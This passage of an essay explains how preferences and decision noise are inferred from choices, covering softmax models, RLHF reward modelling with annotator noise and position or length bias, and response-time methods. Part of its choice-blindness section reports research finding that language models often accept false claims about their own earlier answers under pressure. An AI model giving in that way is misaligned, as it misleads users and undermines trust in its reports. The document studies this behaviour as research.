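The second kind of learner follows the softmax rule throughout, and her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. She keeps making mistakes, and their frequency shows how close the options are in reward. The observer can convert the overall frequency of each action into a reward, as in the film example, and the average error in the observer's estimates will shrink towards zero. The observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards, so the scale and the zero point are assumed.

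Neither kind of learner allows for lasting perseveration. A person who keeps returning to a worse option out of habit loses something on average in every round, so she doesn't meet the "no regret" condition. If she follows the softmax rule with a repetition term, the observer will overestimate her preference, like the analyst in the earlier example who ignored the order of the choices, and watching her for longer wouldn't correct this.

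### Fitting preferences and imperfections together

The Preference-Behavior Model combines many of these processes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied it to choices by the language models Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Researchers can ask language models thousands of questions and instruct them to have particular priorities, which then serve as a rough standard for checking the estimates.

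The preference part of the model gives weights to the chooser's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. The behavioural part has five parameters. Two describe planning: a discount factor, and the probability ω of considering only the current round. The other three are β, a lapse rate ε and a repetition bias b. Within each kind of planning, the probability of an action a is proportional to:

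exp[βQ(a) + b] if a was the previous action, and exp[βQ(a)] otherwise

Here Q(a) is the expected utility of the action, including later rounds if the chooser plans ahead. The model mixes the two kinds of planning in proportions 1 − ω and ω, then adds lapses. The repetition bias affects the current choice but not planning, so the model treats repetition as a habit rather than a way to avoid a penalty for switching. That is reasonable in these games, because their rules don't penalize switching.

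The language models played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In a public goods game, contributing tokens raises the players' total earnings but lowers the contributor's own. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose part of their tokens if they contribute too little. In a resource game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 15 preference tests, in which they made one-off choices. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five.

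Without instructions about priorities, all three language models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally in the preference tests, but their estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in every game. Limited planning can't fully explain this difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

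The researchers then instructed the language models to follow 23 profiles with known target weights. The estimates broadly matched the targets, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the preference tests, but individual estimates could still be far off. When the instructions told the language models to care only about the environment (a target weight of 1), the estimated weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the resource game. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or the inference model may have inferred the wrong weight from their choices. Tests on simulated choosers with known weights would help to decide between these explanations.

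Estimating preferences and behaviour together gave the best predictions for new scenarios within each game. It beat fixing the preferences at their targets and estimating only the behaviour, so the departures from the targets seem to reflect something consistent in the choices. It also beat estimating preferences while assuming nearly perfect decisions, but that comparison removes all the behavioural processes together, so it doesn't show how much the repetition bias contributes.

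In a harder test, Abels and colleagues used all the parameters estimated in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best.

This comparison favours the fitted model because real choosers make mistakes and the perfect planner hardly ever does. A better test of the preferences would give both models the same behavioural parameters and vary only the weights. The researchers also compared the weights directly, and estimates from one game usually correlated with those from another about as strongly as the instructed targets did. That is better evidence that the weights describe something stable, although stable errors in the model could also produce such correlations.

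Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't prove a unique separation between preferences and decision-making. A low contribution might come from indifference to the partner, heavy discounting or limited planning. When the choices fit more than one of these explanations, the result depends on the priors. Their priors favour full planning and consistent choice, so the method tends to attribute unexplained behaviour to preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these priors are a normative assumption. A researcher who expected more mistakes could reach different conclusions from the same choices.

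## How does the problem affect AI systems trained on human preference judgements?

Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and mistakes together. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually fit the plain Bradley–Terry model instead, which fixes β at 1. Annotators, who are often paid online workers, compare the answers to each question, or prompt. "Value" here means the score the reward model gives an answer.

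### Noise turns into smaller score differences

Suppose answer A is worth 2 points more than answer B to everyone who compares them. Annotators with β = 1 pick A 88% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices with β fixed at 1 scores A 2 points above B. Annotators with β = 0.5 pick A only 73% of the time. If β is still fixed at 1, their extra errors lower the estimated difference in quality, and the model scores A only 1 point above B.

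If noise halves every difference, the developer can compensate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training objective, which is the average score of the system's answers minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is:

odds of A against B after training = starting odds × exp[(score of A − score of B)/λ]

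Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. If A scores 1 point higher than the other answer and λ = 0.5, training raises the chance of A to 88%. If noise halves the score difference, the chance rises only to 73%, but lowering λ to 0.25 brings it back to 88%. A developer who tunes λ by looking at the results may therefore correct an error that shrinks every score difference by the same factor, without noticing it.

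Changing λ cannot correct noise that affects some qualities more than others. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 2 points more than an inaccurate one, and a polite answer is worth 1 point more than a curt one. Annotators notice politeness easily and judge it with β = 1. Checking facts is harder, so annotators choose with β = 0.25 when two answers differ only in accuracy. The reward model then gives 0.5 points for accuracy and 1 for politeness. It scores a polite, inaccurate answer half a point above a curt, accurate one, although annotators value the accurate one a point more. Changing λ affects only how strongly training favours the inaccurate answer.

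Differences in annotator consistency between topics cause a similar problem. If annotators are half as consistent on medical questions as on recipes, training will change the system's medical answers too little. A smaller λ would correct the medical answers but change the recipes too much.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of random errors by swapping labels in a public set of comparisons and training reward models of two sizes on them. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score difference in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took 32.6%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts shrinkage of roughly this size. If annotators pick an answer 90% of the time, its log-odds are 2.2. Swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers the rate to 77% and the log-odds to 1.2.

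Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the differences between scores shrink.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they affect. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. People do make more errors on close comparisons, but this test overstates the harm because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while annotators who can't tell two answers apart would still get about half right.

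### Position, style and repetition

An annotator sees new answers in almost every comparison, unlike a person in a bandit task, who sees the same options repeatedly, so she can rarely repeat an earlier choice. She can only form habits around something that recurs, such as the side of the screen or a style of writing.

Suppose an annotator's true log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B are 1, and her position bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer is on the left. When A is on the left, its log-odds are 2 and she picks it 88% of the time. When A is on the right, the bias cancels her preference and she picks it 50% of the time. Developers usually randomise the order, so A wins 69% of comparisons overall. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives log-odds of 0.80, which understates her preference by a fifth.

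| True log-odds | Picks A on the left | Picks A on the right | Overall | Inferred log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 93% | 2.61 |

A tendency to click the same side as last time has the same effect. The software places the answers without regard to her last click. If the tendency's strength is 1, it therefore favours A in half the comparisons and B in the other half, so she again picks A 69% of the time.

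In bandit tasks, unmodelled perseveration made the inferred preference too large, because the last option chosen was usually the better one. Randomising the side on which each response appears breaks the link between repetition and the better option, so repetition then acts as noise. A developer who records the sides can also separate the preference from the bias, as an analyst can by recording the order of bandit choices.

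Randomising the sides doesn't help with style, because an answer keeps its style wherever it appears. If an annotator habitually favours the longer answer by 0.5 in log-odds, the reward model will score longer answers half a point higher. With λ = 0.5, a system that was as likely to give a short answer as an equally good long one will give the long one 73% of the time after training. The annotator's choices don't show whether she values the extra detail or takes length as a quick sign of effort. Noise in the labels can make the reward model favour length even more. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped, which removed all information about quality from the labels.

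There is little direct evidence that annotators repeat their earlier choices. Neither Wu's experiment with annotators nor the analysis of ratings by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tests for it. A researcher testing for it would need each annotator's judgements in the order they were made, with a record of which answer was on which side. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the annotators. The effect could therefore be anywhere from trivial to large.

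Older evidence of position bias comes from outside AI. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The worked example's bias of 1 in log-odds is not extreme by comparison, since it gives a ratio of 2.7 to one between two identical options. But position may matter less when people have real differences to judge.

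### How consistent are annotators?

The most direct test of consistency is to give someone the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

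If every pair were equally hard and there were no ties, 68% agreement would mean that people pick the answer they generally prefer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68. But participants could rate two answers as about the same, and a change from a preference to a tie counts as a disagreement, so fewer than 32% of the choices may have reversed. With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the comparisons coming from only ten people.

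Agreement was 73.9% when the person had called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when she had called it "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons the observed gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. These pairs have cleaner labels, but the reported accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model handles close comparisons.

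#### Ratings that change

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate answers from language models, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

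The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of error because it covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with the same meaning, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

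In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no opinion to report. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations.

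When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from small groups, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but if the two halves rated the same number of prompts, removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

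These findings show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Ratings are also harder to repeat than comparisons, because a person may use the scale differently on another day and still prefer the same answer.

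#### Choices that people don't recognise

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their choice. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, she praised the other answer as accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

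This effect, known as choice blindness, had already appeared in experiments with faces and moral opinions. It means a written justification is weak evidence that a label reflects a considered preference. But the 91% failure to notice swaps doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software records the original choice and Wu did not ask people to compare the same pairs again. Someone could have a good reason for preferring an answer and still fail to recognise its text a moment later.

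Replacing people with language models doesn't guarantee more stable judgements. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When the conversation kept only the choice and not the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still corrected the mistake almost every time. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time when explicitly pressured to change a choice it had reported correctly. The tested models are now well behind the best available ones, which may behave differently.

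#### The annotator's state

Collecting many labels averages out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or distressing work could cause a shared shift in what people prefer. Suppose annotators are normally indifferent between a soothing answer and a plain one, but under strain they favour the soothing answer with log-odds of 1. If they make half their judgements under strain, they choose the soothing answer 62% of the time overall, and the reward model scores it 0.47 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes that estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

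The idea that an annotator's state affects their choices is still a hypothesis. Datasets rarely record anything about that state, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare answers. If developers recorded workload and time on task, they could test the hypothesis by looking for shifts in how the same person chooses, much as researchers do in bandit tasks with models of attentive and inattentive periods.

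### Noise and real disagreement

When half the annotators prefer A and half prefer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score. Everyone may be indifferent and picking at random, or there may be two groups with firm and opposite preferences. If people are indifferent, the system can give either answer. If there are two groups, either answer will disappoint half the users, and a better system might ask what they want. Asking the same annotators again distinguishes the two cases. Indifferent people will agree with their earlier choice half the time, and people with firm preferences nearly always.

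Most real data will contain both noise and real differences between people, and comparing how often people agree with themselves and with each other shows how much of each. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68% of the time. Wu cites an agreement rate of 63% between researchers and annotators in the dataset used for the label-swapping experiment. If both figures came from the same task, people would disagree with each other 37% of the time and with themselves 32% of the time, so most of the disagreement between people would be noise. The two tasks are very different, so this calculation only shows the method.

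Differences in consistency can also make a reward model reflect one group's preferences more than another's, even when the groups are equally large and their preferences equally strong. Suppose half the annotators prefer a blunt answer by 1 point and the other half prefer a gentle one by 1 point. If those who prefer the blunt answer choose with β = 2 and the others with β = 0.5, the blunt answer wins 63% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.53 higher.

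Repeating questions may not reveal that annotators interpret the instructions differently, because each annotator may still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, but it may disappear once the instructions say which meaning the developer intends. To find such cases, researchers can interview annotators or check whether groups differ on particular items more than expected from their other answers.

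### Separating the average score from its spread

One way to represent disagreement is to give each answer two numbers, an average score M and a standard deviation S that describes how much its value varies between judgements. The probability that A beats B is then:

P(A) = Φ[(M_A − M_B)/√(S_A² + S_B²)]

This resembles the total uncertainty term in Gershman's model of exploration. A large spread moves the probability toward 50% without changing the average scores, so the model no longer has to represent all disagreement as a smaller difference in score.

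However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. Adding a constant to every M doesn't change the differences between them, and multiplying every M and every S by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio of each difference to its combined spread. An average difference of 1 with a combined spread of 2 therefore gives the same 69% as a difference of 5 with a combined spread of 10. The proof concerns the zero point and the common scale, so it doesn't rule out learning from many comparisons that one answer is more contested than another.

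Their solution is to ask whether each answer, judged by itself, passes two fixed thresholds of quality, t₁ and t₂. For example, t₁ might separate bad answers from acceptable ones, and t₂ acceptable ones from good ones. The probability of passing each threshold is Φ[(M − t)/S]. This gives two equations for the two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers that Φ turns into the two probabilities, the solution is:

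S = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

M = t₁ + S × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1. An answer that passes the lower one in 84% of judgements and the upper one in 50% has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its average M is 1 and its spread S is 1. Another answer passes them in 69% and 50% of judgements, which gives z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so its average is also 1 but its spread is 2. If people compared the two answers directly, each would win half the time, and the result would not show that opinions vary more about the second.

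Fang and colleagues report that adding threshold labels improved both the reward models and the systems trained on them, in simulations and on four datasets with divided preferences. The labels in the experiments came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, because existing datasets seldom include such labels. The proof assumes that the labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying values. If a judge model rates answers by a different standard from the annotators', the zero point and scale will reflect the judge's standard.

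A correctly estimated S still mixes noise with real disagreement. Someone who changes her mind every day and a group of people with fixed but different tastes can produce the same spread. Researchers would need repeated judgements from the same people to separate noise from disagreement.

### Letting β vary

Another approach keeps one score per answer and lets β differ between judgements. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) make β a function of information x about the annotator, such as age or expertise, and estimate this function together with the scores. The log-odds of choosing A are then β(x) times the score difference.

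Doubling β(x) and halving every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so part of β(x) has to be set in advance. Suppose β is 1 for novices and 1 + γ for experts. If novices pick A 62% of the time and experts pick it 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.5 and 1. The score difference is then 0.5 and γ is 1, which means the experts are twice as consistent.

This calculation assumes that everyone shares the same scores. If experts pick A more often because it matters more to them, the model will still estimate that they are more consistent. Liu and colleagues also allow β to be negative for some annotators, which they describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But a group with the opposite taste would produce the same choices. This is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, and who counts as irrational depends on which group's β we fixed as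 positive.

#### Lowering β for suspected bias

Earlier methods let β vary with the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise or the difficulty of the comparison, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Their own method adjusts it according to the answer that the annotator chose. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set:

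β = 1/(1 + exp[−k(θ − D)])

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05.

Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. With β = 0.05 for the three choices and 0.95 for the other, it scores the correct answer about 2.5 points higher. In this method, β works as a weight on each label and no longer describes how people choose. The probabilities of the two possible choices must add up to 100%, but here they would be 92% for the correct answer and 47% for the biased one, because β depends on which answer the person picked.

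Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases. In one example, people who read about a politically active woman called Linda tend to think that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated annotators by making the biased answer win three comparisons out of four. On the larger dataset, a language model trained with the adjusted β then gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with β fixed at 1.

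The method's success depends on how accurate the judge is. For the 21 types of bias in which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by more than 80 points over training with a fixed β. For the four types in which the judge was close to guessing, accuracy improved by at most 1 point.

The judge model labels choices that look biased, using a standard of correctness that Horter and colleagues set. They chose θ and k using questions with known answers, and on the larger dataset they used 20 labelled examples per bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where these tended to be wrong. This is reasonable for the question about Linda, because probability theory determines the answer. Nobody has a agreed answer to whether a reply about abortion is too cautious, and a judge that labelled one side's choices as biased would remove that side's preferences from the reward model.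 Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. Those cases are a small part of what annotators judge.

### Changing the question instead of the model

Developers can also try to get people to choose the way the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simple driving game. Participants learned that they would lose a point for each move, gain a point for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short clips of a car's route.

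There are two natural ways to judge a clip. One is to add up the points earned in it, and the other is to ask how good the driver's decisions were. A car that picks up a nearby coin may earn more points in the clip than a car that heads straight for the goal, although heading for the goal is the better decision. A program that assumes people add up points will misread someone who judges decisions. The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging and compared them with a control group:

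| Change | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant total for each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| The same training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Rewording the question is the easiest change. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the others were asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The effects and the groups were both small. Showing the totals worked well, but developers can do this only when they already know the reward function.

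Choices that fit the assumed model more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. After training, people's choices followed the points earned more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed worse than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from totals. For instance, if two clips have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move changes both totals equally.

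The experiments did not involve language models. In most language model training, people compare single answers, and the two ways of judging then lead to the same choice model, so the results matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps. The experiments show that a developer can reduce a mismatch by changing the instructions as well as the equations. The researchers had taught everyone in the game the same rewards, so they knew that they had changed only how people expressed their preferences. A developer who trains annotators to judge political neutrality or emotional support has no known rewards to check against, and the training may change what the annotators prefer.

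## What data beyond the choices themselves can separate the causes?

Software that records a choice can also record how long the person took to make it. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when two are close, so response times contain information about values that the choices lack. Researchers can learn more by changing the experiment, such as by making some of the participant's choices for them. In the learning tasks, value here means a learned expectation of reward. Elsewhere, it means a lasting preference or the score of an answer.

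### Caution and preference

In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about options A and B until it favours one of them strongly enough. The evidence starts midway between two boundaries that are a distance a apart. It moves towards A's boundary at an average rate v, called the drift rate, with random fluctuations along the way, and she chooses the option whose boundary it reaches first. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, then:

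P(A) = 1/[1 + exp(−av)]

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(av/2)

The term tanh(av/2) equals P(A) − P(B). The formula for P(A) is the softmax rule with log-odds of av, so choices alone determine only the product of a and v. These two women choose A equally often:

| | Boundary separation a | Drift rate v | Chooses A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, clear preference | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 s |
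| Cautious, weaker preference | 2 | 0.695 | 80% | 0.87 s |

An analyst can use decision times to tell the hasty woman from the cautious one. Dividing P(A) − P(B) by the mean decision time gives 2v/a, which is 2.78 for the hasty woman and 0.695 for the cautious one. Together with av = 1.39, this determines both a and v. The recorded time also includes the time she needs to see the options and press a key, which the analyst has to estimate or assume.

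In learning models, researchers usually set the drift rate to b(Q_A − Q_B), where b is the person's sensitivity to value differences. The β of the softmax rule is then a × b, where a is the distance between the decision boundaries. A low β can therefore come from haste or from weak sensitivity, and response times can distinguish the two. They can't show whether a patient's low drift rate comes from caring little about the reward or from processing it noisily, because doubling the drift rate, the boundaries and the size of the noise together leaves every choice and response time the same. Researchers fix the noise at 1 only by convention.

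### Response times in learning models

Pedersen and Frank (2020), in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, describe software for fitting reinforcement learning models that replace the softmax rule with a drift-diffusion process. Their main advantage is better estimates from short records. Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, calculate how many more participants a study needs when estimates are poor. To detect a correlation of 0.3 between the learning rate and some other measure, a researcher needs about 136 people, 60% more than the 85 or so that the usual calculation suggests. We would expect this increase if true and estimated learning rates correlated at about 0.79.

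Adding response times substantially improved the recovery of learning rates in both simulated and real data. In simulations, combining response times with priors gave the best results. In real data, priors reduced the benefit of response times, possibly because the priors were wrong. Vidal-Perez and colleagues had a similar problem when their prior pulled φ towards zero.

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, measured how much response times improve estimates from the two-step task, where a first choice leads to one pair of options 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time. Their model estimates how much a person relies on planning ahead rather than repeating first choices that led to rewards. With 200 simulated rounds, true and estimated planning weights correlated at 0.61 using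 choices alone and at 0.90 using choices and response times. For the learning rate in the first step, the correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.68. The planning estimate improves more because planning affects response times directly, as people who plan ahead respond faster when the first choice leads to its usual pair.

Their model also has a perseveration term, but it adds this term to an option's value before calculating the drift rate. Response times therefore help estimate the sum of value and perseveration, but researchers still need the sequence of choices and rewards to separate the two.

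Joint models can change conclusions about patients. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* applies one to the kind of key-pressing task that Collins reanalysed. The paper reports that patients with schizophrenia had a lower learning rate, which an earlier choice-only analysis of the same data had missed. The joint model predicted a later test accurately, while the choice-only model's predictions were too high. But if Collins is right that the slow process in this task is a habit, the lower rate may describe how patients form habits rather than how they learn from reward.

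Every joint model also adds assumptions about response times. According to *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, the usual combination of drift diffusion and value learning fails to reproduce important features of response times during learning. If a model describes response times incorrectly, fitting them can bias the value estimates.

### Where a past choice acts

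A past choice could influence the next one in two ways in the drift-diffusion model. It could move the starting point closer to the boundary of the option chosen last, or it could make the evidence drift towards that boundary. Suppose two options are equally good, a is 2, and a person repeats her last choice 60% of the time. Starting 0.2 closer to one boundary would produce this, and so would an extra drift of about 0.2 per second. The two accounts differ once we sort her choices by speed:

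| Decision time | Repeats, shifted starting point | Repeats, biased drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 83% | 60% |
| 0.3 s | 72% | 60% |
| 1 s | 52% | 60% |
| 2 s | 50% | 60% |

A head start matters less the longer she deliberates, whereas a biased drift keeps adding to the evidence.

In *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019) compared the two accounts in six perception experiments, in which people judged, for example, which way a cloud of dots was moving. People who repeated themselves more had a larger drift bias towards their last choice, but their starting points did not predict how much they repeated. Earlier theories had assumed a shifted starting point. The pattern held after correct and incorrect answers, and in the two experiments that gave no feedback. The starting point moved slightly, but mostly away from the previous choice. In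 most of the experiments, the best model included both effects.

This result makes it harder to use response times to separate perseveration from value. If perseveration shifted the starting point, an analyst could rely on the slower choices, where the effect fades. But a drift bias produces the same choices and response times as a slight preference for the option chosen last. Urai and colleagues studied judgements with a correct answer, however, and habits in choices between rewards may work differently.

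### Inferring a preference without assuming a noise distribution

Economists have used response times to relax a different assumption, about the shape of the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that we rely on such an assumption when we infer that a person prefers A to B because she picks A more often. In their example, someone whose appetite for risk varies between occasions chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but when she prefers the gamble she tends to prefer it by more, and its average utility is higher by 0.05. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that she prefers the certain payment.

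Response times can reveal the asymmetry if people choose faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment. In the example, the difference never exceeds 0.83 in favour of the certain payment but reaches 2.31 in favour of the gamble, so the fastest 20% of her choices are all gambles.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that we can infer a preference for A, whatever the shape of the noise, if the following holds for every time t:

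P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t)

F_A(t) is the share of A choices that the person makes within time t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. For A to pass the test, she must have chosen A at least as often as B within every time t. The certain payment fails among the fast choices, and the gamble fails over the whole record, so the analyst avoids a wrong conclusion by drawing none.

The test is conservative but useful. It always identifies the option with the higher utility when the data come from a drift-diffusion process or from the standard economic models with symmetric noise. It can also work despite some unrelated variation in response times. But it shows only which option a person prefers, not how strongly.

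An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can use response times to predict choices between options that a person has never compared. Suppose she picks Z over X 80% of the time and Z over Y 90% of the time. Under the theorem, the analyst compares the (1 − p)/p quantile of her times for choosing Z in each pair, where p is how often she chooses it. This is the 25th percentile against X and the 11th against Y. If these times are 0.9 and 0.6 seconds, the slower time against X implies that Z beats X by less than it beats Y, so she prefers X to Y. The choice frequencies suggest the same, but comparing frequencies across pairs requires the stronger assumption that the noise has the same shape in both.

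The response-time test does not rule out habit. If a woman picks A often and quickly because she always has, her choices will pass the test, and the analyst will infer that she prefers A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies make response times harder to interpret, and that researchers will have to distinguish time spent deciding from time spent reading.

### Response times in AI preference learning

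The case for using response times in AI is strongest where people nearly always give the same answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose users skip most of the products it recommends. Suppose a user has a boundary separation of a = 2 and drifts towards skipping at a rate of 2 for a tent and 4 for a lawnmower. She skips the tent 98.2% of the time and the lawnmower 99.97% of the time, so her choices hardly show which she likes less. Her mean decision times differ more clearly, at 0.48 seconds for the tent and 0.25 for the lawnmower. By a rough calculation, the difference between the products would reach two standard errors after about 230 choices per product, but only nine response times.

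Their method divides the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, by the mean decision time. This gives the ratio 2v/a again, which is twice as large for the lawnmower as for the tent. If a product's value is a weighted sum of its features, ordinary linear regression can then estimate the weights from many products together. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times made the program better at finding a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. The response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and did not make results worse when preferences were weak. The theory assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model, with the same non-decision time for every question.

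Annotators usually judge each pair of AI answers only once, so a developer can't average the response times for a pair. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the order of the times. They warn that response times are "noisy and confounded", because some annotators are faster than others and some tasks are harder. They rank each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest, and train the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones.

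Suppose an annotator makes one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the reward model has to assign a score difference of 1.7 to one and 0.5 to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her two choices have the same joint probability whichever comparison gets the larger difference. *ResponseRank* also uses the order of her response times. Her choices and that order together have a probability of 42% if the faster comparison gets the larger difference, and 17% if the slower one does. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can include comparisons without response times by putting each in its own group.

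With simulated annotators, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% of the data. The simulated response times reflected preference strength by construction, so this shows that the method can use response times when they do. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between language model answers by 227 crowdworkers. Response times were not a useful signal there, even though the researchers ranked times only within annotators and grouped the comparisons by length. They suspect that the annotation procedure was the cause, because annotators also had to rate how strong their preference was and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times.

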